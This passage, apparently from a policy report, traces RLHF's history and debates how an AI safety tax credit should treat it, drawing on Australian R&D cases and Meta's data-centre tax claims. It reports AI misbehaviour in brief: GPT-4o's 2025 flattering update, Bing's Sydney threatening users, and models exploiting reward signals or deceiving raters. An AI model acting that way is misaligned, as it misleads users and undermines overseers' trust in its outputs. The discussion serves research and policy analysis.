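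ChatGPT followed within days. OpenAI said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT with slight differences in data collection. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Leike later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

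### The dispute over what the research caused

Christiano published his account in a defence of RLHF research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed it in the comments. Both men think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they see it as a drawback if a technique brings such AI sooner.

Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He later attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He doubted that others would have done the same work at the time. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with the original group, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training.

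Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons of OpenAI's supervised and RLHF models that showed real but modest differences. He thought ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

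Christiano also expected that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka did not accept the example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercialization.

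Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. They disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka assumed that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into advanced AI than most AI investment does, and he gave some weight to a much larger effect from competition between companies.

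These figures are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, not only its use of RLHF. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020.

In February 2023 Habryka described what he took to be a natural experiment: the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sometimes called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. He argued that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and had ended up with a product that was not commercially viable. His evidence about the training was weak because it came from guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done its supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find, which makes it even harder to compare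 with ChatGPT.

Christiano argued that RLHF made later alignment research possible. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if somebody did. Once the basic method worked, researchers could study its failures in real systems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need the same techniques. OpenAI researchers had also used RLHF to train models to summarize whole books, a task whose results people cannot easily check. He added that withholding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

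He conceded that he had underestimated, by a factor of about a hundred, how large models would have to be before methods such as debate started giving interesting results. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF, and he considered this the most convincing argument against the value of the early work. He also did not think that improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment research, and wanted each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

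### Supervised and preference training since then

One experiment had already cast some doubt on Christiano's claim about supervised training. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only imitated written answers. The comparison favoured InstructGPT, however, because it had also learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would spend the same amount on written examples, but they could not run one because their data collection was already so expensive.

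Later research gave each man some support. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any comparisons. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. That is roughly what Christiano would have predicted, although the underlying model was newer.

Meta nevertheless relied on RLHF when it built a chatbot for wide release. Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* (2023) that they stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 because the model's answers were by then often as good as those their annotators wrote. They collected comparisons between answers instead, gathering more than a million. Many on the team had at first preferred supervised training, but they found reinforcement learning highly effective, especially given its cost. People can recognize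 better answers than they can write, which gives RLHF a practical advantage that a test of finished models would miss.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike the training data better than models trained with supervised learning, but gave less varied answers. This result fits Habryka's view that much of RLHF's commercial value lay in control. A company has to worry about how its chatbot behaves with strangers trying to embarrass it, and average quality on friendly questions is a poor guide to that.

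The two men had mostly argued about RLHF and imitation, but a method between them soon became popular. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the best possible model so that the model's own probabilities stand in for the reward, which turns the pairwise loss into:

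> loss = −log σ( β log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Training then makes the preferred answer more likely than it was under the original model, and the rejected answer less likely. The method is simpler than RLHF, and many developers of open models adopted it. Its success suggests that more of RLHF's benefit came from the human comparisons than from reinforcement learning.

The evidence suggests that Christiano is right that others would eventually have developed RLHF anyway, but it gives little indication of when. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer on human ratings, and Ziegler and colleagues described this work as concurrent with their own. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so that work was hardly more independent of the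 original group than Anthropic's was.

No experiment has separated the effect of RLHF from everything else that was new about ChatGPT. OpenAI released the chat format, the free access and the better-trained model on the same day, and nobody knows how many of the 100 million users a version trained only by supervised learning would have attracted. Habryka was probably right that human comparisons made chatbots better and easier to control than imitation alone. His claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference was too strong, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying models since GPT-3.

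### RLHF beside checkable answers

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from automatic checks. A computer can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a program against tests, so these tasks need neither human raters nor a reward model. Developers still use RLHF and related methods for what is harder to check automatically, such as tone, helpfulness, essay quality and when to refuse a request.

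The largest American developers no longer publish full details of their training, so open models give the clearest view. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) mainly on checkable problems and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness near the end. It used those preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it found that the model could learn to exploit them if trained on them for longer. Stiennon and colleagues had measured the same over-optimization in summaries five years earlier.

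AI models now also supply much of the feedback. In December 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers according to a written list of principles. For its V3.2 model of December 2025, DeepSeek combined training on reasoning and on human preferences in a single stage, and had another model grade open-ended answers against criteria written for each prompt. By 2026, humans can contribute to the feedback mainly by writing the criteria and checking the graders, and a company's accounts may not separate RLHF from other training.

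### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on feedback can also make a model less safe. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

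The company traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had made several changes at once, each of which looked helpful on its own, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

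Researchers already knew about this tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's views to a correct one. Ouyang and colleagues had raised a related concern about whose preferences a model serves, since a business might want one that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, even if the users don't want that.

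OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add such tests and to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release. To build these tests, a company has to study where people's ratings mislead, as the invented developer's rater research did.

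## RLHF under a purpose test

Research into where people's ratings mislead has a clear safety purpose. The training that uses those ratings is harder to classify, because a developer trains its chatbot both to avoid harm and to please customers. Lawmakers who choose a purpose test have to decide how much of the aim must be safety. If the law credits research done "primarily" to reduce harm, safety must be the main aim. "Solely" would disqualify research with any commercial aim, while "partly" would allow safety to be one aim among several.

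The table applies the three wordings to spending on RLHF at four dates.

| Spending | Safety as the sole aim | Safety as the dominant aim | Safety as one aim among several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: games and simulated robots | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| 2019–2020: language models | Fails | Probably passes for the team, less clear for the company | Passes |
| 2021–2022: InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Fails | Some experiments pass, training a model for sale probably fails | Passes |
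| 2023 onwards: commercial chatbots | Fails | Mostly fails | Passes |

### The early research

A tax examiner judging the 2017 experiments would start with Christiano's 2015 post on the idea, because nobody could claim a safety credit then, so he had no tax reason to exaggerate his concern. In 2023 he explained that the simplest plausible plans for alignment have people judge what an AI system does and then train it on those judgements. He said he had expected simple versions to run into problems, and had wanted a working system so that researchers would take those problems seriously and look for remedies. This explanation deserves less weight than the older documents because he gave it years later while defending his record, but it is consistent with the 2017 paper.

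The experiments would still fail the purpose test if safety had to be the sole aim, because Christiano and his co-authors also had the practical aim of extending reinforcement learning, and said so in the paper. A sole-purpose rule would penalize them for their candour, and later applicants would learn to leave such statements out. It would also exclude much applied safety research, since a method that makes a system do what people want is nearly always useful to somebody.

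One way to find a project's dominant aim is to ask, for each aim, whether the project would have gone ahead without it. Christiano had reason to run the experiments even if nobody could ever sell the result, and it is hard to see why he would have chosen them without a safety reason. His co-authors at DeepMind, part of a commercial company, may have seen the work differently. OpenAI was then a nonprofit without a commercial product, so it probably did not fund the work to increase sales. (It also owed no income tax, so only a refundable credit would have helped it.) Notes from the discussions where managers approved the project would show what each organization hoped to gain.

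The researchers estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $61 in computing and rating work, so a 25% credit on those costs would have been worth only about $15. Salaries would have made up most of any claim.

The 2019 and 2020 papers alone do not show which aim was dominant. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement learning both practical and safe, without ranking the two, and Stiennon and colleagues gave long-term worries about misalignment as only part of their motivation. An examiner would need to see the plans behind the papers. Christiano had meant to finish a language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and hoped to build a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, though he later judged both timelines too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Amplification is a proposal in which people use AI systems to help them judge work they could not judge alone.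 A team that only wanted better summaries would not need it, so a dated plan that included it would be good evidence that safety came first.

OpenAI's purpose is harder to establish for this period. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, the year of the summarization paper. A researcher could have seen an experiment as a step towards amplification while the executive who approved its budget saw it as product development.

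### Training for customers

By the time of InstructGPT, the result of a purpose test depends heavily on whose purpose counts. Ouyang and colleagues distinguished their project from ordinary commercial fine-tuning, which is fair evidence of the alignment team's purpose. But the team trained its models on requests from OpenAI's customers, and the company then made the resulting models the default for paying developers.

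If the team's purpose counts, the whole project might pass, including training the versions that OpenAI sold. Companies could easily exploit that rule by moving product training into their alignment teams. If the company's purpose counts, an examiner has to separate experiments, such as those on the alignment tax, from the work of preparing a model for sale. Budget approvals and release criteria would help the examiner more than the published paper, because they record what the company required before spending money or launching a product.

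OpenAI relied on imitation to train its main InstructGPT models until late 2022. Under a purpose test, that training would qualify as readily as RLHF if it had the same aim, so the company would have no tax reason to prefer one method to the other.

The test also excludes side effects, which is a drawback for anyone worried about capability spillovers. Habryka argued that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. Even if he was right and the researchers had agreed with him, their purpose need not have changed, because people can foresee a result without aiming at it. An examiner would not have to settle how RLHF affected the pace of AI development, but the government might subsidize research that sped it up.

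From 2023, developers used RLHF or related methods to train every major chatbot. Safety remained one of their real aims, since they trained models to refuse dangerous requests and make fewer things up. An executive could therefore truthfully say that reducing harm was one purpose of the entire training budget. Under the weakest wording, the hypothetical developer would collect the full $25 million for its RLHF training.

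That claim would fail a dominant-purpose test. The developer would still train its assistant if safety were no concern, because customers want one that follows instructions, but it would not spend $100 million on the training without customers. However, some of the spending might deserve separate treatment. Suppose that 15% of the comparisons concern dangerous requests. If the law allowed the budget line to be divided, the developer could claim $3.75 million on the $15 million spent on them.

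Dividing RLHF spending between safety and commercial purposes would not be straightforward. A rater who prefers a polite refusal to a rude one is judging both safety and customer service. If a developer mixes preference training with other training, as DeepSeek did for V3.2, the computing bill would not separate the costs of the two. Even if the developer divided the spending honestly, the credit would not add to safety spending, because the developer would have trained its assistant to refuse dangerous requests anyway.

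Christiano demands an argument for each project's value to alignment, which suggests a more practical test than asking what people had in mind. He favours research on failures too rare to show up in the training data, and on getting correct answers where people cannot easily judge them. He also wants researchers to create small examples of dangerous behaviour so they can study it. A tax authority could require a company to make a similar argument in writing before a project starts, explaining which failure it fears and how the work might reduce it. The developer could make a good argument for its research into its raters' mistakes, but not for the routine training of its assistant.

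### How Australia establishes purpose

Australian companies can claim a tax offset, a reduction in the tax they owe, for two kinds of research and development. Core activities are experiments conducted for the purpose of generating new knowledge, and supporting activities must be directly related to core ones. If a supporting activity produces goods or services, or is directly related to producing them, the company must undertake it for the dominant purpose of supporting core research, as the Federal Court of Australia has set out. The same rule applies to activities that the law excludes from core research. Pattens' *The "Dominant Purpose" Test*, a guide for claimants, gives market research as an example.

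The guide defines the dominant purpose as the prevailing, most influential or chief reason for an activity. In *"Dominant Purpose" test in the R&D Tax Incentive*, the accounting firm PwC suggests that claimants compare a supporting activity's commercial purpose with its research purpose, and refers them to a 1996 tax-avoidance case for the meaning of "dominant". Companies therefore have a general definition and a list of questions, and must make the judgement themselves before an official checks it.

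A similar rule for a safety credit would apply the stricter test wherever RLHF produced something for sale. A developer that trained a model only to compare two ways of collecting ratings would have little difficulty qualifying. If it trained its commercial assistant and later let safety researchers study the data, it would fail the stricter test, because the research was not the main reason for the training.

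*JLSP and Innovation Australia*, decided in January 2016, depended partly on whose purpose counts. A company had run clinical trials under contract, and Innovation Australia, the body that decided which activities were eligible, had refused its claim. The company took the dispute to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. According to Swanson Reed, a tax consultancy, the tribunal agreed with Innovation Australia that the company claiming the offset must itself have the purpose of generating new knowledge. But it found that this company did, because it had intended to learn about the drug's efficacy even though it was working under contract. The government's summary, *AAT decision*, presents the outcome as support for Innovation Australia's reading of the law, although the company won on eligibility.

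The tribunal also considered whether "the purpose" in the definition of core research means the dominant purpose, a question that FB Rice also takes up in *Is 'the' purpose for undertaking R&D...*. The tribunal gave weight to the law's use of "the purpose" rather than "a purpose". In a safety credit, the choice between "the" and "a" could decide whether $100 million of product training qualifies.

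Under the tribunal's approach, Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF would matter only as evidence of OpenAI's reasons. The contractors who rated answers could have worked purely for the money without affecting OpenAI's claim. A data-labelling company claiming the credit for the same ratings would have to show its own safety purpose.

The right purpose does not guarantee payment in Australia. After the decision, the Australian Taxation Office, which handles the expenditure side of claims, reminded companies that they generally cannot claim for activities they conduct for somebody else, or for spending they have not put at risk. These conditions exclude some undeserving claims without anyone having to examine motives.

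Commercial work can also fail a purpose test. In *Fresh Administrative Appeals Tribunal decision on R&D activities*, Iwanuscha and Patrick describe a 2023 case about customized shoes for a professional basketball player. The tribunal found that the company, Active Sports Management, had not made the shoes for the purpose of creating new knowledge. It also found no systematic process of work and no attempt to resolve a technical uncertainty. It upheld the refusal of the whole claim.

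As the shoe case illustrates, Australian officials can check a claimed purpose against the way a company worked, because someone looking for new knowledge usually states a hypothesis, tests it and evaluates the result. A safety purpose is harder to check this way. A study of raters' mistakes might follow the same steps whether the company fears that its model will learn to manipulate people or just wants better ratings for its next product. An examiner of a safety credit would therefore have to rely more on what the company wrote about its reasons.

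Reliance on documents has already caused problems in Australia. In January 2025, the Administrative Review Tribunal ruled against the company Body by Michael because combining existing processes did not establish that the outcome was unknown. But PwC reports that the tribunal also criticized officials for demanding onerous documentation that the law did not require, which made it harder for small businesses to qualify. An AI laboratory with a tax department could produce a safety rationale for every project more easily than a company with three researchers, whatever either intended.

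Judgements about purpose can also come very late. Swanson Reed's *ART decision (Ultimate Vision Inventions Pty Ltd) finds R&D Activities not eligible* (2025) describes a dispute over health and fitness software that a company developed in the financial years 2014 to 2016. The tribunal heard the case for a second time and rejected the claim in September 2025. On that timetable, an official would have settled a claim for the 2017 experiments on RLHF well after ChatGPT appeared, and would have been tempted to treat the later commercial success as evidence of the researchers' original purpose.

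### Relabelling and Meta's data centres

Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) studied a Chinese policy that gave companies a lower tax rate if they reported research spending above a threshold, and found that part of the increase in reported research came from relabelling other expenses. RLHF would be easier to relabel as safety work than most expenses, because safety researchers developed it and published papers that describe it as alignment work.

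A dispute over the general American research credit involves much larger sums. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that Meta classifies its AI data centres as "pilot models" for tax purposes. The newspaper relied on securities filings and four people who knew about Meta's operations. The credit covers supplies for experiments but not for standard business operations, and Meta was claiming it for chips from Nvidia and other companies. Two people said that Meta labelled chips for AI data centres differently from chips for ordinary ones.

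Meta's research credits rose from $700 million in 2023, before it began using this approach, to $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025. TechRadar's *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers* attributes all of the 2024 and 2025 credits to data centres, but the filings do not break them down. If Meta's other research credits had stayed at $700 million a year, data centres would account for about $4.5 billion of the $5.9 billion. Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions* reports that seven Democratic senators who wrote to Meta in October thought a substantial share of the credits came from data centres, but acknowledged that it was unclear exactly how the company had obtained them.

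Meta at first declined to explain what made the buildings experimental. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said it had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and used incentives Congress established decades ago. After the senators' letter, he gave the more specific defence that data centres designed for AI need extensive testing that nobody can simulate (VietnamPlus, *Meta gặp rắc rối với khoản miễn giảm thuế*).

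Stone's argument has some merit, because a very large group of chips can fail in ways that a small one does not, and engineers may discover these failures only by building it. But a real experiment in one part of a data centre does not make every chip in it a research supply. Shawn Marchant, a tax expert whom Mint quotes in *Meta's AI Data Center tax strategy that saves billions*, said he would be sceptical of applying the credit to all of them. Meta also expects to use the centres in its business, much as a chatbot developer expects to sell the model it has experimented on. Under a dominant-purpose rule, the company would have to say which use justified the purchase, and the answer might differ between the first thousand chips and the last thousand.

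The claim may be lawful, but Meta has prepared in case it is not. It increased its reserve for disputed tax positions from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years, and the first uncertainty it lists is its research credits. *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the senators asked how much of each year's credit went to chips, computing equipment and other data-centre materials, and wanted an answer by the end of October. They also asked about a $355 million tax break that Meta had received a decade earlier, tied to the pay of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the grounds that he was a researcher.

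### Would companies game a safety credit?

Arbel doubts that AI laboratories would redirect safety subsidies into capabilities research. He argues that they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to redirect modest subsidies "would be economically irrational". The laboratories would also risk damaging their reputations.

This is a good answer to the worry that a developer might take $3.75 million for interpretability research and spend it on a more powerful model instead. If that model is worth building, the developer can probably finance it already, so it would gain little by disguising the project and inventing safety results.

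Relabelling requires no such scheme, and its main expense is paperwork. The hypothetical developer trains the same assistant with the same staff and computing power, describes the $100 million as safety work, and claims $25 million. That is nearly three times the $8.75 million it could earn from its interpretability and rater research together.

The risk of an audit may not put it off. Suppose that if an examiner refuses the claim, the developer loses the credit and pays a penalty equal to 20% of it, or $5 million. With p as the probability of refusal, its expected gain in millions of dollars is:

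> 25 × (1 − p) − 5 × p

At a 50% chance of refusal, the developer can still expect to gain $10 million. The claim stops being worthwhile only when the chance of refusal exceeds about 83%. (This leaves out legal costs and interest, which would lower the figure somewhat.)

Concern for reputation did not stop Meta from using its approach for about two years before the press reported it. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the approach and has since pitched it to other companies. Laboratories that present themselves as careful may have more to lose than Meta if someone exposes a dubious claim. But a company that counts its product training as safety work can announce a much larger safety budget, which would improve its reputation while people believed the figure.

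The wording of the purpose test determines how well Arbel and Eyal-Cohen's attestation and audits would catch false claims. If safety only has to be one of several aims, the developer's chief executive can honestly attest that the whole $100 million qualifies. If safety must be the dominant aim, the executive has to sign a statement that it mattered more than sales when the company trained a commercial product. An auditor can compare that statement with the company's budget approvals and release criteria.

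## RLHF under an activity list

Under an activity list, a company would show that its work matched a description in the law, and no executive would have to sign a statement about why the company trained its chatbot. Whether RLHF qualified would depend on who wrote the description and when. Congress has never enacted such a list for AI safety, but researchers and funders have published agendas of the safety problems they most want solved. Officials drafting a list would probably have borrowed from the latest one.

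### The agendas of 2016, 2021 and 2025

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems a year before Christiano and colleagues published their experiments, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The problem closest to RLHF was scalable oversight, which meant making the robot respect "aspects of the objective that are too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training". A person might need hours to judge whether an office was clean. Designers would be tempted to reward the robot for something easier to check, such as the absence of visible dirt, and the robot might then sweep the dirt under a rug.

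One suggested remedy was to train a model to predict the reward from a few real evaluations and use its predictions the rest of the time. Amodei and colleagues proposed trying this on Atari games and thought people might later supply the rewards directly. Christiano and colleagues did almost exactly this, except that their raters compared clips instead of scoring them. RLHF therefore fits the 2016 entry, although the method was not yet called that.

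The agenda anticipated RLHF so well partly because Christiano helped to write it, as did Amodei, who managed him at OpenAI the following year. Most of the researchers Christiano spoke to still thought RLHF was impractical, so officials who consulted a broader group of experts might have left it out. The agenda also named problems instead of methods, which helped. A 2016 list of established methods could have included adversarial training, but it could hardly have included a technique that nobody had yet made work on difficult tasks.

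Amodei and colleagues added that progress on scalable oversight would probably help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety". An examiner applying a purpose test could treat that remark as evidence against a safety purpose, but it would make no difference under an activity list.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a revised and longer agenda with four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. Alignment research was to build models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". RLHF fits that description well, since a reward model learns human values that nobody can write down as a formula.

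The detailed suggestions under the alignment heading are less clear-cut. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended work on "steerable and controllable text generation", which could make chatbots friendlier and more honest. That would cover InstructGPT, which OpenAI was then testing with customers. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted researchers to search learned reward functions for loopholes, and warned that a model can win human approval by deceiving people. A list based on this agenda would have covered both RLHF training and research into how RLHF fails, at the same rate of credit.

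Nine months later Hendrycks was more doubtful about this kind of training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika, noted that developers were using reinforcement learning to fit language models to users' preferences on general tasks such as summarizing and writing code. This could amount to making the models more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". A credit that copied the 2021 agenda would have kept paying for such training after the agenda's lead author had begun to question it.

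The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published the most recent of the three agendas in 2025 for a research fund called the Alignment Project. In an entry on reward models, UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* assumes that developers train on the scores these models produce. It calls for research into how AI models exploit those scores and into errors that come from "the limitations of human judgment". The entry covers research into where raters fail but not ordinary RLHF, so the invented developer would receive $5 million for its rater research and nothing for training its assistant.

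Scalable oversight is still on the research agenda, but the term's meaning has narrowed. UK AISI now explains it with a question: "How can we correctly reward desired behaviours beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge them?" In ordinary RLHF, people judge the answers themselves. If Congress had put "scalable oversight" into law in 2016 without defining it, examiners could have accepted RLHF then and refused it now, with no change in the law. They could also have kept accepting it, reasoning that Congress meant what researchers meant by the term in 2016.

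UK AISI uses a purpose test as well as a list. According to its *Our priority research areas*, a project must aim either to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security or to design systems that do not attempt them. The fund also welcomes projects on problems it has not listed. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that some areas are described in more detail mainly because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that the amount of detail does not indicate importance. A grant-maker can work with an uneven list because it reads each proposal before it pays. But companies claim a tax credit themselves, usually after they have spent the money, and a claim for work missing from the list is refused.

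### Three ways to word the entry

Even if officials had agreed that RLHF belonged on the list, they would have had to describe it, and two other methods serve much the same purpose. Rafailov and colleagues showed that direct preference optimization optimizes the same mathematical objective without reinforcement learning. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) explains that training on AI feedback works much like RLHF, except that a language model does the rating.

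The table shows how three possible wordings would treat each method.

| Wording of the entry | RLHF | Direct preference optimization | AI feedback | What else could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" | Yes | No | No | Very little |
| "Preference-based training" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all chatbot tuning, and many systems that recommend products or rank advertisements |
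| "Alignment techniques" | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | Any work with the right stated aim |

The wording "reinforcement learning from human feedback" excludes direct preference optimization, which involves no reinforcement learning, and AI feedback, which does not come from a human rater. The specialist literature gives an examiner little support for a more generous reading. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts the method with RLHF, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes AI feedback as "an alternative approach to RLHF". The 2023 survey also covers only methods that keep learning the reward from people during training. Under that definition, a developer that collected all its human ratings before training might not qualify.

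This narrow wording could lead developers to choose a more expensive method. Suppose the invented developer could get an equally good assistant for $80 million with direct preference optimization instead of $100 million with RLHF. After a 25% credit that covers only RLHF, RLHF costs the developer $75 million, so it keeps using RLHF. The government then pays $25 million, and the assistant costs $20 million more to build than it needed to.

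An entry for human feedback would also give an odd result for the method in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which partly replaced RLHF. Anthropic used people's ratings to make its model helpful and AI feedback to make it harmless. The entry would therefore cover the work on helpfulness, which customers pay for, but not the work on avoiding harm.

"Preference-based training" would cover all three methods equally. But *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* points out that companies have long used people's choices to improve recommendations, advertising, search and machine translation. An online shop that trained its recommendations on customers' clicks could therefore claim the credit. A developer that taught its model to refuse dangerous requests purely from written examples could not, because its training didn't involve comparing answers.

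Listing "alignment techniques" avoids these technical accidents but makes eligibility depend on purpose again, as ARI's heading for alignment does. A developer could claim that almost any work on getting models to follow instructions has the right purpose.

### Too late and then too long

A list of named methods is likely to leave out a new method when it most needs money. If Congress had listed the accepted methods in 2016 and updated the list every five years, it would have added RLHF in 2021, after the experiments with robots, stories and summaries, and just as OpenAI was trying the method out on customers. The credit would not have covered the work in the years when it was hardest to justify commercially.

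The history of RLHF does not show that such a gap would have done much harm, because OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the research without a credit and the early experiments were cheap by the industry's standards. But there would be no similar record of a method that companies decided not to develop for lack of money.

The opposite error is easier to quantify. If RLHF had been on the list once it became standard in 2023, the invented developer would have received $25 million a year for training it would have done anyway. If Congress did not update the list until 2026, the developer would collect $75 million for 2023 to 2025. If Congress made no update during the ten years that ARI proposes for its credit, the total would be $250 million.

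Adding RLHF to a list that already covered interpretability and rater research would raise the government's yearly cost from $8.75 million to $33.75 million without producing any more safety work. The government would then pay about $2.60 for each additional dollar of safety spending, instead of 67 cents.

Limiting the credit to increases over the previous year would reduce the waste but not end it. If the developer gained customers and raised its RLHF budget from $100 million to $120 million, it would still receive $5 million for an increase that its sales had already justified.

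### Why lawmakers might still prefer a list

Companies can predict how a well-written list will apply to them. If the list names rater research, the hypothetical developer's managers can count on the full $5 million when they set the budget, instead of discounting it for the risk that an examiner refuses the claim.

With an activity list, examiners also don't need to judge motives. Anthropic gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI. One was to learn how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, and another was to save time collecting new human ratings whenever the objective changes. Under a purpose test, an examiner would have to decide which mattered more. If a list included AI feedback, the examiner would only have to check training records and computing bills to confirm that Anthropic used it. A list would also spare small companies some paperwork.

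A list also lets a legislature estimate the cost of each activity before voting on it. Members of Congress considering an entry on RLHF could ask how much developers already spend on it. If ten companies resembled the invented developer, they would spend $1 billion a year on RLHF, and the entry would cost $250 million a year. Members could then vote to remove that entry and keep the rest. They could not make the same estimate under a purpose test, because nobody knows in advance how companies will describe their aims.

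These advantages are why a legislature might accept some mistakes about which work qualifies. But the advantages depend on list entries that describe what researchers do.

### Revising and narrowing the list

Regular revision would reduce both delays. UK AISI calls its wider research agenda a "snapshot in time" and has changed its programme as AI capabilities and risks have changed. A government could revise a tax list on a fixed schedule, as the Dutch government does with its list of energy-saving equipment. If a method can become standard at any time between two reviews, the government overpays for half the interval on average. For the invented developer's RLHF training, the average overpayment would be $62.5 million with reviews every five years and $12.5 million with annual reviews.

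Revising the list every five years is clearly too slow for AI, since only 14 months separated the 2021 agenda from ChatGPT. But annual revision makes the credit less predictable, and a company may hesitate to start a three-year project if its activity could be removed from the list after one year. Lawmakers could let research projects keep the credit they started with for a few years. They would have to exclude continuing operations from this protection, or the developer could describe its yearly training of the assistant as one long project.

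Revising the list also encourages lobbying, and a new method may have only a few researchers to argue for it. Officials should therefore be able to add a method quickly, based on a short application from anyone who can explain what risk it might reduce.

Narrower entries do more to save money, because they can leave out the product training from the start. An entry for rater research could read:

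> research into where human or AI raters make mistakes, or how models learn to exploit those mistakes, other than routine checks on the quality of ratings

This entry would pay the invented developer $5 million and produce $8 million of additional research, a cost of 62.5 cents per additional dollar of research. The words "or AI" keep the entry current as models do more of the rating. Without the exclusion at the end, developers could claim the credit for ordinary quality control, since any developer that buys ratings checks some of them.

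Examiners could compare a claim with published work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), written by 32 researchers, nearly all of them at universities, examines where the method falls short. The UK AISI agenda contains more specific projects, such as studying what happens when judges see only part of a model's answer, or hiding flaws in a reward model to see whether other researchers can find them. A company has less reason to pay for these projects than for ordinary training, though better ratings would also help it sell its chatbot.

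Some entries could include a technical condition. UK AISI asks for a test of how well reward models judge research advice, and for evidence that scores on it do not simply rise with general progress in AI. A tax list could require the same evidence for work on safety tests. That would exclude tests that mostly measure how capable a model is, but companies would have to run the experiment before they knew whether they qualified.

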